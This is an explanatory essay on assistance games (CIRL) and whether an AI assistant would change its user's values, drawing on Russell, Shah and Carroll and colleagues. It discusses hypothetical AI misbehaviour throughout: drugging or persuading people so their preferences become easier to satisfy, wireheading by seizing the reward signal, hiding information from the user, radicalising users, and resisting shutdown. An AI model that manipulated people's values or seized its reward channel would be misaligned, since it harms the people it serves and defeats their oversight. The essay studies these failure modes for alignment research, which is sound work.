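# Would an AI assistant refrain from physically changing human values because humans object to it?

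## What an assistance game assumes about the human

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that works for a person. The two share a goal, but at the outset only the person knows what it is, so the machine has to infer it from what the person does. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people would want, study these games because people may give a powerful machine the wrong goal. A machine that stays uncertain about the goal has a reason to watch, ask and accept correction.

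Suppose the owner of a bare yard asks a very capable assistant to build her a garden. The assistant could spend a season digging, planting and watering. It could also put a drug in her tea that makes her content with bare earth, which would take only an afternoon. Either way, she ends up happy with her yard. Whether an assistance game rules out the drug depends on how the game represents the owner, and the original form of the game leaves out the part of her that the drug acts on.

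Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) set out that original form in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (CIRL). Later researchers adopted the name "assistance game" because "cooperative" already has another meaning in game theory, as *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* explains. Hadfield-Menell, though, described CIRL as the simplest base case of a wider class of assistance games in an interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk.

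### The game

CIRL extends the Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of planning. An MDP has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, and a reward function that scores what happens. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and planning means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward. For a gardener working alone to a written plan, the state is what grows where, the actions are digging and planting, and the reward measures how closely the yard matches the plan.

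CIRL adds a second player and hides the plan from one of them. Its parts are these:

| Part | What it is | In the garden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $S$ | the states of the world | what grows where, how wet the soil is |
| $A^H$, $A^R$ | the human's actions and the assistant's | she picks out seed; it digs and plants |
| $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ | the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | watered seed probably sprouts |
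| $\Theta$ | the set of possible reward parameters θ, each a full account of what the human might value | roses, or vegetables, or a lawn |
| $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ | the reward that both players share | how good this yard is for someone who wants roses |
| $P_0(s_0, \theta)$ | a probability distribution over the first state and θ | how likely each taste is before the assistant has met her |
| $\gamma$ | a discount factor between 0 and 1 | how much next year's garden counts against this year's |

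The game begins with a single draw from $P_0$, which sets the first state and θ. Only the human sees θ, though both players know $P_0$. At every step, both see the state, both act, both earn the same reward, and $T$ produces the next state. The assistant aims to earn reward for the human, not to copy her tastes. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot that watches people in the morning and infers that they want coffee should make them coffee, not start wanting coffee itself.

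A pair of policies, $\pi^H$ for the human and $\pi^R$ for the assistant, earns an expected total that Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, write in this form:

$$J(\pi^H, \pi^R) = \mathbb{E}_{(s_0,\theta)\sim P_0}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

Most of what follows depends on the subscript. The assistant cannot see the owner's real θ, so it maximises the average reward over every θ she might have, weighted by the probability its prior gives each one. If the prior gives a 70 per cent chance that she wants roses and a 30 per cent chance that she wants vegetables, and the right planting is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, then planting roses has an expected reward of 0.7 and planting vegetables 0.3. The assistant therefore plants roses if it has not yet learned anything.

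If the human's policy is held fixed, the assistant faces a partially observable MDP, which is a planning problem for one player who cannot see part of the state. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that there is always an optimal pair of policies that depends only on the current state and the assistant's belief about θ, so the players need no other information about the history of play.

### How the assistant learns θ

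That belief moves by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\theta \mid a^H) \propto P(a^H \mid \theta)\, P(\theta)$$

The assistant updates the probability of each θ by multiplying it by the chance that someone with that θ would have done what the owner just did, then rescaling the results so that they sum to one. That chance comes from the human model, which the assistant must already have. Without some assumption about how wants lead to actions, the assistant could learn nothing about what the owner wants from watching her choose seed.

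The usual assumption is that people are Boltzmann-rational, which means that they choose better options more often, with a probability that rises exponentially with an option's value:

$$\pi^H(a^H \mid s; \theta) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s, a^H; \theta)\big)$$

Here $Q$ is the total reward that someone with that θ could expect after the action, and β sets how reliably she picks the best action. Suppose the owner chooses tomato seed over a rose bush. If tomatoes are worth 1 and roses 0 to a vegetable-lover, the reverse is true for a rose-lover, and β is 2, then a vegetable-lover would choose the tomatoes about 88 per cent of the time and a rose-lover about 12 per cent. After seeing her choice, the assistant raises its probability that she is a vegetable-lover from 30 per cent to 76 per cent and changes what it plants. If β were zero, her choice would be random and the probability would stay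 at 30 per cent. As β grows without limit, her chance of choosing wrongly falls to zero, so a single choice is enough to show which she prefers.

A robot that assumes the person is perfectly rational may still fail to infer their goal. Lazarski and Fisac consider a robot and a person stacking blocks into one of two shapes, where the next block can go at the side or on top. The first shape requires the side, while the second can be finished either way. However rational the robot takes the person to be, seeing them place a block at the side raises its belief $b$ that they want the first shape to at most $2b/(1+b)$. If $b$ starts below one third, it stays below one half, so if the person wants the first shape, the robot completes the wrong one whatever they do. Lazarski and Fisac solve this by having the robot assume that the person chooses moves in order to be understood, as a teacher would.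 The robot can then tell the two goals apart from a single move.

What the assistant learns from a person's action depends heavily on an assumption about people that it did not get from watching them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) calls the Boltzmann model "clearly wrong" as a description of how people give feedback. One mistake the paper mentions is inferring that an unskilled chess player is trying to lose.

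The prior also limits what the assistant can learn. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each θ by the likelihood of the evidence, so a θ that starts at zero stays at zero. Filan said in the interview that inference can recover from a prior that is off by a factor of two, but not from one whose support leaves out the truth. If the owner wants a moss garden and $\Theta$ contains only roses, vegetables and lawns, the assistant will never infer that she wants moss, however often she points at it.

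### Where the owner's brain is missing

θ turns up in three places in this machinery: the opening draw, the reward and the human's policy. It never turns up as something that an action produces. The transition function takes in a state and two actions and gives out a new state, and θ is not in the state.

In *AssistanceZero*, for example, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft. There θ is the finished house, specified block by block, and it is one of more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. The assistant has over 20,000 actions, which all consist of moving, placing a block, breaking a block or doing nothing. The assistant is useful, since a simulated builder completed more of the house with its help while making 158 block placements and removals instead of about 200. None of its actions changes which house the builder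 wants, which is a harmless simplification in a game about houses.

More recent theory lets preferences vary but still assumes that the assistant cannot influence them. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) analyses a repeated game in which each round has its own θ, but nature fixes the whole sequence before play starts. The owner may want roses in May and vegetables in June, but nothing the assistant does in May affects what the owner wants in June. The paper's guarantees for learning to assist depend on the sequence being fixed in advance. It also proves that such learning faces fundamental limits once later preferences can depend on earlier rounds.

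*Biased reward-learning in CIRL* adds a manipulative first move to the assistant's list of actions, which might be drugging, brain surgery or effective propaganda. If the assistant makes the move, the human afterwards acts on a different parameter, θ′; if not, she acts on θ. CIRL allows this behaviour, since a policy may depend on everything that has happened so far, but in general no single θ in the game fits it. The compound reward "θ′ if drugged, θ if not" doesn't work, because $R$ depends only on the present state and actions, and the drugging is in the past. The standard game can therefore represent an owner who behaves differently after the drug, but not the fact that she now values different things. An assistant that reasons within this game can only account for her new contentment by changing its estimate of θ, so when it sees her smile at the mud, it raises the probability that she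 liked mud all along.

A reader replying to the same post pointed out that both players see the state $s$, while θ is hidden from the assistant, so the human's mind cannot be part of $s$. To model an assistant that changes the human's values, the game would need another hidden state for the human and a transition function that can affect it.

One way to include the owner's brain, then, is to add a second component, $s^H$, to the state for the brain's condition. The assistant's actions can change $s^H$ as they change the soil, while θ stays fixed and determines the value of every outcome, including changes to the brain. Giving her the drug is an ordinary action that leaves the yard bare and her brain content, and θ scores that result as it would score a dead hedge. For this to work, θ has to include more than a liking for roses. It also has to score the owner's possible states of mind, including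 states in which she would want other things. Part of θ is therefore a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences she has or how she comes by them.

In the interview, Hadfield-Menell said that whether there is such a fixed θ depends on what θ is meant to capture. If θ is something like a welfare function in moral philosophy, it is reasonable to treat it as static, but its connection to behaviour may be very complicated, and it becomes doubtful that people know their own θ at the start. If θ is how someone feels from day to day, it fits the usual models of behaviour better, but the assumption that it never changes "is just wrong". The drug case needs the first reading, so it faces both of that reading's difficulties.

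The other way is to let θ itself change. Carroll and colleagues do this with a transition function $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$, in which an action can alter what the person values as well as the world. Their θ covers anything in the person's mind that affects how she rates an outcome, such as tastes, beliefs and moods. This model can represent the drug turning an owner who rates bare earth badly into one who rates it well. But "maximise expected reward" is then an incomplete instruction, because the same yard has two scores and somebody has to decide which one counts.

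The two models are closer than they look. Carroll and colleagues prove that an ordinary MDP with a fixed reward can reproduce any chosen way of scoring a whole history of states and values, if its state records that history. Neither model determines which scoring to use. They also warn that moving a changing θ into the state can make this choice implicitly. The natural reading is then to score each moment by the values the person has at that moment, and by that standard a drugged owner in a bare yard is doing well.

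### Tampering, persuasion and learning

Some changes in what the owner asks for do not injure her. Tampering changes a person's values by acting on the brain or mind in a way that bypasses her judgement, as the drug in the tea does. Persuasion changes them through reasons that she can weigh and reject, as when the assistant argues that gravel would save water. Ordinary learning leaves her values unchanged but changes what she knows about them or about the world, as when she tastes a home-grown tomato and discovers that she likes it.

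*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models a person who is still learning what she wants. She chooses among options with fixed rewards that she doesn't know and discovers by trying them. A robot sees which options she tries but not the rewards she gets. Her early choices are therefore poor evidence of what she wants, and an assistant that took them at face value would mistake her learning for a change in her values.

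These distinctions are hard to apply in practice. Carroll and colleagues think that a change of belief should generally not count as a change of reward function, but they point out that methods for learning rewards from behaviour do not separate preferences from beliefs, moods and appetites. *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too* gives awkward examples on both sides. Its author once completely reversed a political position within about half an hour of hearing a new argument. People also drink to lower their own inhibitions, choosing a chemical change to their brains. The owner's tea differs from her wine because she had no say in the tea, and a model that recorded only the chemistry would not capture that difference.

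### The embedded-agency objection

Much of decision theory treats an agent as something outside the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this with Alexei, who plays a video game through a screen and a controller. The game cannot change anything inside his head, so he can treat himself as a single unchanging thing. Its other character, Emmy, acts in the real world and is made of the same stuff as everything around her, so she can be modified too. Arbital's *Cartesian agent* calls the line around an agent like Alexei the Cartesian boundary, and only sensory information and motor outputs cross it. It describes a real human as a collection of atoms within the physical universe, of the same kind as the atoms outside.

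*Embedded Agency* is mainly about machines that have to reason about themselves as part of the world. *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too* applies the same idea to the person the machine serves. CIRL treats the owner like Alexei, with a θ that no action can change and a clean channel of behaviour through which the assistant learns about it, but she is actually part of the world, like Emmy. Nothing fundamental stops an AI from modifying people, by means that range from drugs to wholesale replacement. The channel is also vulnerable, since an assistant that takes instructions from a keyboard may seize the keyboard or mistake a cat on the keys for its owner.

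In its simplest form, the objection is that a capable enough assistant can change the values it is there to serve. The owner's values depend on her brain, which is a physical object that such an assistant can act on just as it acts on the yard.

The argument's premises are hard to reject. The argument does not require that values are nothing more than brain states, only that drugs can alter what people want, as alcohol does. But it shows only what an assistant could do. A proof of good behaviour in the standard game does not carry over to a world where the assistant can alter its owner's brain, because the standard game leaves out that action. Whether an assistant would choose the drug depends on how its objective scores an owner who is content with a bare yard. Defenders reply that a well-specified assistant would score that outcome by the wishes she had when she asked for a garden.

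## The argument that a well-specified assistant will not tamper

Defenders of assistance games grant that a capable assistant could drug its owner. They deny that it would, and their reply has four premises:

1. One fixed θ judges every outcome, including changes to the owner's brain.
2. The assistant gains nothing by steering what it learns about θ.
3. The owner's θ ranks tampering low enough that something else the assistant could do beats it.
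4. The assistant's prior and human model let it find this out.

So the assistant refrains.

The later sections test the premises in this order. The conclusion follows from them because the assistant's only aim is to maximize reward as measured by the owner's θ. If it knows that the drug scores worse by θ than some other plan, it chooses the other plan. Premise 1 establishes that the owner's θ is the one that counts. Premise 2 rules out the assistant arranging its own evidence until it believes in a θ that is easier to satisfy. Premises 3 and 4 require showing that people do mind tampering and that designers can build an assistant able to discover this, and no theorem about the game can show either.

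The assistant rejects drugging people for the same reason it rejects paving the yard, so it needs neither a rule against drugging people nor an opinion that doing so is wrong.

### The garden when the assistant knows she objects

The argument is easiest to follow when the assistant already knows θ. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0 to the owner, building the garden is worth 6, and drugging her is worth −20. Once drugged, she would rate her bare yard at 10.

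| What the assistant does | Score by her original values | Score by the values she has afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Builds the garden | 6 | 6 |
| Drugs her and leaves the yard bare | −20 | 10 |

Under premise 1, only the middle column counts. The assistant compares 0, 6 and −20 and builds the garden. It may correctly predict that the drugged owner would be delighted, but it treats that as just another fact about the future. A stronger drug that raised the 10 to 1,000 would make no difference, because the −20 would stay the same.

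Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the inventors of CIRL, answers a similar worry in *Human Compatible* (2019). He imagines that Harriet wants to climb Everest and has a robot that could carry her to the top. She would object strenuously, because she would lose the challenge and the elation of meeting it. Russell answers that the consequences of a plan include everything Harriet goes through, not just where she ends up. The drug is the same sort of shortcut, since it gives the owner the contentment she hoped to get from a garden without giving her the garden.

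A second system faces the same choice, but its reward is whatever rating the owner gives her yard at the end of the season. The last column shows those ratings, 10 for the drug and 6 for the garden, so this system drugs her. It may know everything the assistant knows, including how horrified she would be if she found out today, but acting on that knowledge would not increase its reward. A stronger drug does increase this system's reward, so it has more to gain from tampering as it gets better at it.

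Russell thinks social media already works somewhat like this. Recommendation algorithms earn reward for clicks, and people with more extreme views are easier to predict, so an algorithm can raise its score by making its users' views more extreme. *Human Compatible* blames this effect for the resurgence of fascism, while Russell's later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, says only that it "may be contributing" to polarisation. The way companies define the reward clearly creates this incentive, and the argument about assistants doesn't depend on how far real algorithms have acted on it.

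The whole −20 comes from the tampering, since a bare yard scores 0. If the owner didn't mind tampering, the drug would score 0 and the assistant would still build the garden. Premise 1 is therefore enough to stop the assistant from using the drug instead of doing the work.

Her objection matters when tampering would help to achieve what she already wants. Suppose a different drug would make her love weeding, and a well-weeded garden is worth 8 to her instead of 6. If she is indifferent to tampering, the assistant builds the garden and drugs her, because 8 is more than 6. If her objection subtracts 20, doing both scores −12, so the assistant only builds the garden. But if she objects mildly and her objection subtracts 1, doing both scores 7, so the assistant drugs her. Unless θ makes her objection a veto, it prevents tampering only when it outweighs what the tampering would gain.

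### Signals of reward and the reward itself

Russell's version of the reply grew out of a problem with reinforcement learning, which trains a machine by trial and error to earn a numerical reward signal. In experiments in the 1950s, rats that could stimulate their own brains by pressing a lever kept pressing it, without stopping to eat or drink, until they collapsed. This is called wireheading, and Russell argues that a capable enough machine would do it too. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, earned +1 for each win and could not affect the code that awarded the point. A far more intelligent successor could work out that such code must exist and persuade people to change it. Where people award the points themselves, the machine could wirehead by manipulating those people.

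Russell gives the remedy in an earlier essay, *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, where he argues that the environment can never supply reward to a machine, only information about reward. When a person presses a button marked 10, her action is evidence of what she likes. A machine that seizes the button destroys that evidence and gains nothing. *Human Compatible* compares the real reward to "brownie points in heaven" and the reward signal to, at best, a tally of them. In the garden example, the owner's smile is the same kind of evidence. The drug keeps her smiling whatever happens, which leaves the yard as bare as before and the assistant with no way to tell what she likes.

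The argument so far covers an assistant that seizes a signal. For changes to the person herself, the essay adds a second step. If the machine has to maximise the human's original reward function, then giving her a new one that is easier to maximise "does not do the robot any good". That condition is premise 1, which Russell introduces as something the designers stipulate. The first step also depends on a condition, which the essay leaves unstated. The assistant's model of the human must treat a drugged smile as no evidence about the yard. If the model treats every smile as evidence about the yard, the assistant will mistake a drugged smile for a sign that the yard is in good shape.

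A machine cannot learn the difference between signal and reward from the signals alone. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* analyses an idealised agent that learns its goal from what it observes. If people send it a large reward whenever something in the world pleases them, it may conclude that sending the reward is what pleases them. No observation can refute this, because both explanations fit every time the reward arrives. The agent then has a reason to take over sending the reward. An assistance game avoids this only because its designers have already specified, in the human model and the set of possible θ, what the signals are evidence of.

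Russell is more cautious about people whose preferences really change. *Human Compatible* distinguishes preference update, which is ordinary learning about one's own tastes, from preference change, which happens without any new evidence about them. His extreme examples of change are drugs and brain surgery. He says a machine might cause such changes on purpose because the new preferences would be easier to satisfy.

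He rejects a ban on changing people's preferences as impossible, because any useful robot changes its owner's experiences, and experiences shape preferences. He suggests instead that machines could learn people's meta-preferences about which processes of preference change are acceptable. Someone might accept whatever values she ends up with after travelling widely or arguing with thoughtful people, without knowing in advance what those values will be, but few people would accept whatever values resulted from a blow to the head. The suggestion makes premise 3 more exact, since θ would score how the owner comes to like bare earth as well as the liking itself.

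Russell's texts also differ about which preferences the machine should serve. In the earlier essay, it maximises the "original" reward function. In the book, it serves people's current preferences and responds as these change over the years, so that machines don't hold society to the morals of the past. But an owner who has been drugged by the tea currently prefers bare earth. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) asks whether a machine should help the person of 2022, the person of 2035 or some average over time, and warns that it might gradually mould the person's preferences until they are easier to satisfy. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* lists removing that incentive as an open research problem. So the earliest statement of the reply is also the most confident, and it depends on stipulating that the machine maximises the original reward function, which Russell later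 treats as an open question.

### What Shah claims for an optimal policy

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, defends a narrower claim in the comments on a blog post, *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences*. The post argues that a prior over preferences is of little use until something links preferences to behaviour. CIRL usually links them by assuming that a person is more or less rational and knows what she wants. Under that assumption, the post argues, an AI could drug people with heroin and would be following its instructions optimally.

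Shah replied by separating two designs. In one, a fixed rule estimates what the person wants from what she does, and a second component chooses actions that score well by the estimate. The second component will learn to fool the first. It gives someone heroin, she asks for more, the rule concludes that she loves heroin, and heroin is easy to supply. In the other design, a single system chooses the policy with the highest expected reward under the prior, as an assistance game requires. If $\hat\theta$ is the rule's estimate after the event, the two systems solve different problems:

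$$\text{two components: } \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(\text{outcome};\,\hat\theta)\big] \qquad\quad \text{assistance game: } \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim P_0}\big[R(\text{outcome};\,\theta)\big]$$

The system's actions help determine $\hat\theta$, but the game draws θ before anyone acts. In the garden, the two-component system infers from the owner's drugged smile that she likes bare earth, and it scores the act at 10. The assistant that knows her θ scores the same act at −20. Both systems infer what she wants from what she does, so learning about values does not by itself prevent tampering. The protection comes from scoring the outcome by a θ that the system cannot change. Shah's conclusion that an optimal policy for such a game will not rig what it learns follows from the rules of probability.

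*Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, a reply to Shah from that post's author, interpreted him as making a stronger claim than he intended. Shah replied that someone with an optimal policy for an assistance game need not worry that the policy will rig the learning process relative to that game's prior. He said he was not arguing that "if you write down an assistance game you automatically get safety". He added that "you're in trouble" if the prior and the update rule themselves lead to bad behaviour, but he expected the trouble to come from the other ways in which maximising a reward can go wrong.

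His heroin example shows one of them. An assistant with a false model of humans might give someone heroin to check whether she likes it, see her ask for more, conclude that she loves it and "pump" her full of it. The assistant would have misread the test rather than rigged it, but she would still end up on heroin. Shah's claim therefore supports premise 2 and leaves premises 3 and 4 open.

It also assumes premise 1, because the game keeps θ fixed. Shah accepted that in the real world someone might not want heroin in the morning but truly want it by night. The policy would then be suboptimal, and he was unsure what it would do.

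The argument assumes premise 4 when it calls the assistant "well-specified", by which Shah means that the designers got the observation model (the human model) and the reward space (the set of θ that the assistant considers possible) exactly correct. He says nobody knows how to do this, so he calls assistance games "math poetry about what we want" and does not offer them as a solution to alignment. He compares them to coherent extrapolated volition, an older proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, which he calls poetry in English, and neither includes a method for building such an AI.

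Premise 4 only requires the assistant to learn that tampering ranks below some alternative, which it could do even if it were wrong about roses. But Shah warns that a small error in the human model might lead to a reward that is only slightly wrong but still disastrous.

If the specification is right, the assistant has good reason to find out what its owner wants before it does anything drastic. Shah imagines a superintelligent assistant with billions of years ahead of it. It should spend a thousand years learning a single bit of information about the reward if that had more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of the result, because a thousand years is only a millionth of a billion. An assistant whose owner wants her garden by summer has far less time to learn what she wants.

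Shah does not work on such algorithms himself, for two reasons. First, they need explicit probabilities over very large sets of possible rewards, and he thought good techniques for this were missing. Laidlaw and colleagues have since made progress on this problem with their Minecraft assistant. Second, companies now build AI with deep learning, which searches for a program that behaves well on the training examples, and many different programs do. Some of them might keep a distribution over θ and narrow it by watching people, but the developers do not choose which kind they get. Even the claim that a system made this way is playing an assistance game would therefore need evidence.

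### Spoken objections and wanted changes

The owner's objection to the drug can take two forms: a low score under her θ, or a spoken "don't". In an assistance game, the low score stops the assistant, and her words are evidence about the score. An assistant that could predict her objection would leave the tea alone even if she had never thought to forbid it. It might also go ahead despite a spoken "no" if it had strong evidence that her θ favoured the change. Shah accepts this implication for an assistant that will not let people switch it off. He says that parents whose toddler wishes them dead during a tantrum serve the toddler best by not killing themselves. The comparison is reasonable if the assistant understands its owner better than she understands herself. If it only believes that it does, it has discounted her "no", which is the best correction available.

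Because θ scores each change to the brain separately, the reply allows for changes that people want. Suppose the owner drinks heavily, wishes she didn't, and could take a medicine that removes the craving. Her θ might score the treatment at 9, and a well-specified assistant would then help her get it. Slipping the same medicine into her tea might score −15. The two scores can differ only if the state includes whether she agreed.

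Russell has a milder example in which Harriet says that she wants to want less cake. He replies that she already prefers a future with less cake but lacks a mind that acts on that preference. On this view, treatment for addiction leaves θ unchanged and repairs the connection between θ and behaviour. This fits the model well, but it also lets a tampering assistant claim that any drug merely brings its owner's behaviour into line with her deeper wishes. Only a correct estimate of θ would show when that claim was false.

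A flat ban on altering brains would block the treatment as well as the drug, and it might fail to block even the drug. Under what Russell calls the loophole principle, people will generally fail to write rules that stop a sufficiently intelligent machine from bringing about something it has an incentive to bring about. For example, a robot ordered not to disable its off switch could surround the switch with a moat full of piranhas. The reply is meant to remove the incentive, so that the assistant has no reason to look for a loophole.

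Russell makes the same kind of argument in *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, where he considers the fear that helpful machines will make people dependent and feeble. He says people do not want that in the long run, so a machine that serves their preferences will sometimes decline to help, as parents at some point stop tying a child's shoelaces. The same argument applies to almost any bad outcome, provided that people really do not want it and the machine can tell. The argument is valid each time, but the whole difficulty is then whether those two conditions hold.

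It doesn't rule out every kind of influence, either. *Observation Interference* (2024) shows that when the human is Boltzmann-rational, an assistant can have an incentive to interfere with what she observes. In a made-up example, roses are better for the owner than privet by 9 points in a sunny yard and by 1 point in a shady one, and both kinds of yard are equally likely. With β at 1, an owner who learns that her yard is shady picks roses only 73 per cent of the time, because the two plants now look almost equally good. An owner who does not know expects a gap of 5 points and picks roses more than 99 per cent of the time. If the assistant hides the light meter that would tell her which yard she has, her average loss from choosing badly falls from about 0.14 to 0.03 points. Hiding it is entirely in the interest of her θ, unless θ also counts being kept uninformed as a loss.

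Persuasion is harder to classify. *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* describes someone who feels sick at the thought of strawberries but would come to love them after a few tries. Most people would let an AI talk her into trying a strawberry but not heroin, and the post suggests that for a very powerful AI the difference between arguing and forcing may almost disappear. Shah agreed that assistance games "don't even come close to addressing" this challenge. The woman who now loves strawberries, the recovered drinker and the owner with her bare yard would all say afterwards that they were glad of the change. The reply offers no way to distinguish these cases except by the score each change received under θ beforehand.

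## Original, current or altered values: which ones judge the change

Premise 1 is that one fixed θ is used to evaluate every outcome, including changes to the owner's brain. This lets the reply count the drug as −20 even though the drugged owner would rate it 10. But a person's earlier wishes should not always take priority. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her be healthier and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If the assistant refuses, it holds her to a wish she has given up. If it aims at her later satisfaction, it may do something worse than order the food, which is to soothe her worries about her health until she eats badly and feels fine about it. She would then be truly satisfied, but the Alice who first asked for help might be horrified.

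### A game in which values can change

Carroll and colleagues study such cases with a dynamic reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), which has five parts:

$$\langle S,\ \Theta,\ A,\ T,\ \{R_\theta\}_{\theta\in\Theta} \rangle$$

$T$ is the transition function described earlier, in which an action can change the person's θ as well as the world. There is a separate reward function for each θ the person could have, and any of them can score any step. The owner's reward function from before drinking the tea can therefore score the contented seasons that would follow, and so can the one from after.

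The system in this model already knows every θ the person could have and what would bring each one about, so any remaining difficulty does not come from ignorance.

The difficulty is what Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous when no single policy is best by every θ that the person could reach. Let $H$ be the horizon (the number of steps that count), and let $V_\theta(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of a policy π over those steps when θ scores every one of them. Then no π satisfies

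$$V_\theta(\pi) \ge V_\theta(\pi') \quad \text{for every policy } \pi' \text{ and every } \theta \in \Theta$$

If the owner would want the garden most both before and after the drug, the assistant can build it. Ambiguity about which of her values to use arises only when she would prefer one plan before the drug and a different plan after it.

The paper's main example concerns Bob and a system that can show him conspiracy theories. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one. If the system does nothing for a step, he returns to his natural state of mind. His scores for a single step are these:

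| | System shows him conspiracy theories | System does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By Bob's natural values | −100 | 10 |
| By his values once converted | 100 | −100 |

Each row applies to every step, whatever state Bob is in. Natural Bob never wants to see the material, even if he were to become a believer, while converted Bob always wants to see it, even if he were to lose his belief, so no policy is best for both.

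### Four ways to keep score

Somebody has to decide which row counts at each step. Four of the possible rules give the following totals over three steps, when Bob starts out in his natural state:

| Whose values score each step | Total to maximise | Never influence Bob | Always influence Bob |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Those he has at that step | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}$ | 30 | 100 |
| Those he had at the start | $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}$ | 30 | −300 |
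| Those he has at the end | $\sum_t R_{\theta_H}$ | 30 | 300 |
| One privileged set, θ* | $\sum_t R_{\theta^*}$ | 30 if θ* is natural, −300 if converted | −300 if θ* is natural, 300 if converted |

Most developers never deliberately choose which values to judge by, but their methods imply a choice. A recommender system rewarded for each click scores each moment by what the user wants at that moment. In standard training on human feedback, people compare responses after reading them, which resembles scoring by final values. If a developer learns a user's preferences once and then optimises a long series of conversations to satisfy them, all of those conversations are scored by the user's initial values.

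Scoring by final values restricts the system least, because Bob's initial opinion has no weight. Converting Bob is worthwhile even with a horizon of a single step, since the converted Bob then looks back and awards 100.

Under Premise 1, which is the last row of the table, everything is judged by one privileged set of values, θ*. In the case of the drug, the obvious candidate for θ* is what the owner wanted before she drank the tea, so her privileged and initial values are the same.

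Carroll and colleagues also examine four other objectives. One looks only a single step ahead, and the other three compare the outcome with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. They conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks influence people would not want or is so cautious that in many settings it permits only inaction.

### Scoring by current values

Judging each moment by the values the person holds at that moment works out badly for Bob, though the rule sounds fair. Influencing him scores −100 at the first step, when he still has his natural values, and 100 at every later step. Over $H$ steps that totals $100(H-2)$, while leaving him alone totals $10H$. With two steps the totals are 0 and 20, so the system leaves him alone. With three steps they are 100 and 30, and from then on the best policy is to change his values at once and keep them changed.

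Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a simple class of cases. The person has two possible sets of values, the outcome of every action is certain, one action replaces her original values with the new ones, and nothing brings the original ones back. If her average reward per step after the change, scored by her new values, can be higher than the best average she could get without it, then every optimal policy under current-value scoring changes her values, provided the horizon is long enough.

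This theorem covers a permanent drug, but not Bob's case, because he recovers when the system stops. Suppose that the garden is worth 6 to the owner every season and that, once drugged, she would rate her bare yard at 10 every season. She rates the first season of drugging at −20 because she still has her original values. After seven seasons, the drug totals 40 and the garden 42. After eight, the drug totals 50 and the garden 48. If she objected a hundred times as strongly, at −2,000, the drug would still overtake the garden in season 503. Her objection counts only in the first season, so later seasons always outweigh it if the assistant serves her for long enough.

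Designers could try to prevent this by making the assistant give less weight to future rewards. With these numbers, a discount factor below about 0.87 makes the garden the better plan. A shorter horizon puts some kinds of influence out of reach and makes others less rewarding, but it also encourages some kinds because the assistant gives less weight to later harm. For example, a recommender that looks only one step ahead will serve clickbait, which gets a click now but leaves the user disillusioned with everything it recommends later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

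A defender of current-value scoring could accept the result for Bob and argue that, if the numbers are right, converting him is best because he gains more than he loses. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes that scores from different times can be added and that Bob's two selves use the same scale. It also assumes that neither self exaggerates. Natural Bob could block the conversion by making his objection stronger as the time horizon lengthens, but converted Bob could then raise his own score in response, and the two could keep exaggerating without limit.

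The rule can even go against a preference that every version of a person shares. Suppose a drug makes the owner enjoy everything more. Before taking it, she rates a season without the drug at 6 and a season with it at −14. After taking it, she would rate them at 30 and 25, so both versions of her prefer no drug. Yet current-value scoring gives 6 a season without the drug, and −14 followed by 25 a season with it, so the drug has the higher total from the third season on.

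Current-value scoring is harmless when the system cannot affect what people will want. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use it in their repeated assistance game, where they score each round by θ, the preferences for that round. Those preferences are fixed in advance, so the assistant has no reason to try to steer them.

### Scoring by initial values

If current values are too easy to tamper with, an alternative is to hold the assistant to the values the person started with. This protects Bob as long as he starts out in his natural state. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when he first uses the assistant, it keeps showing him the material. If he later comes to his senses, it converts him again, because it still serves his initial values.

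Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Regularly asking Bob again would not necessarily help, because if the system has kept his beliefs from changing, he may well say he wants to keep them.

They give a more everyday example from a version of *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking video game. A human player and a robot put onions into pots and use plates to carry the finished soups to a counter. The player cares about the score but also likes some jobs more than others, and doing a job makes the player like it more. Each dish needs three onions but only one plate, so a player who likes handling onions has more to enjoy than one who likes handling plates.

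Now suppose the player starts out liking only plates. A robot that judges each moment by the player's current values has a reason to block the plates until the player turns to onions and learns to love them. A robot that judges by the player's initial values has a reason to stop the player from ever putting an onion in a pot, even when that would raise the score, because the player might come to like onions, which most people would call finding a new interest.

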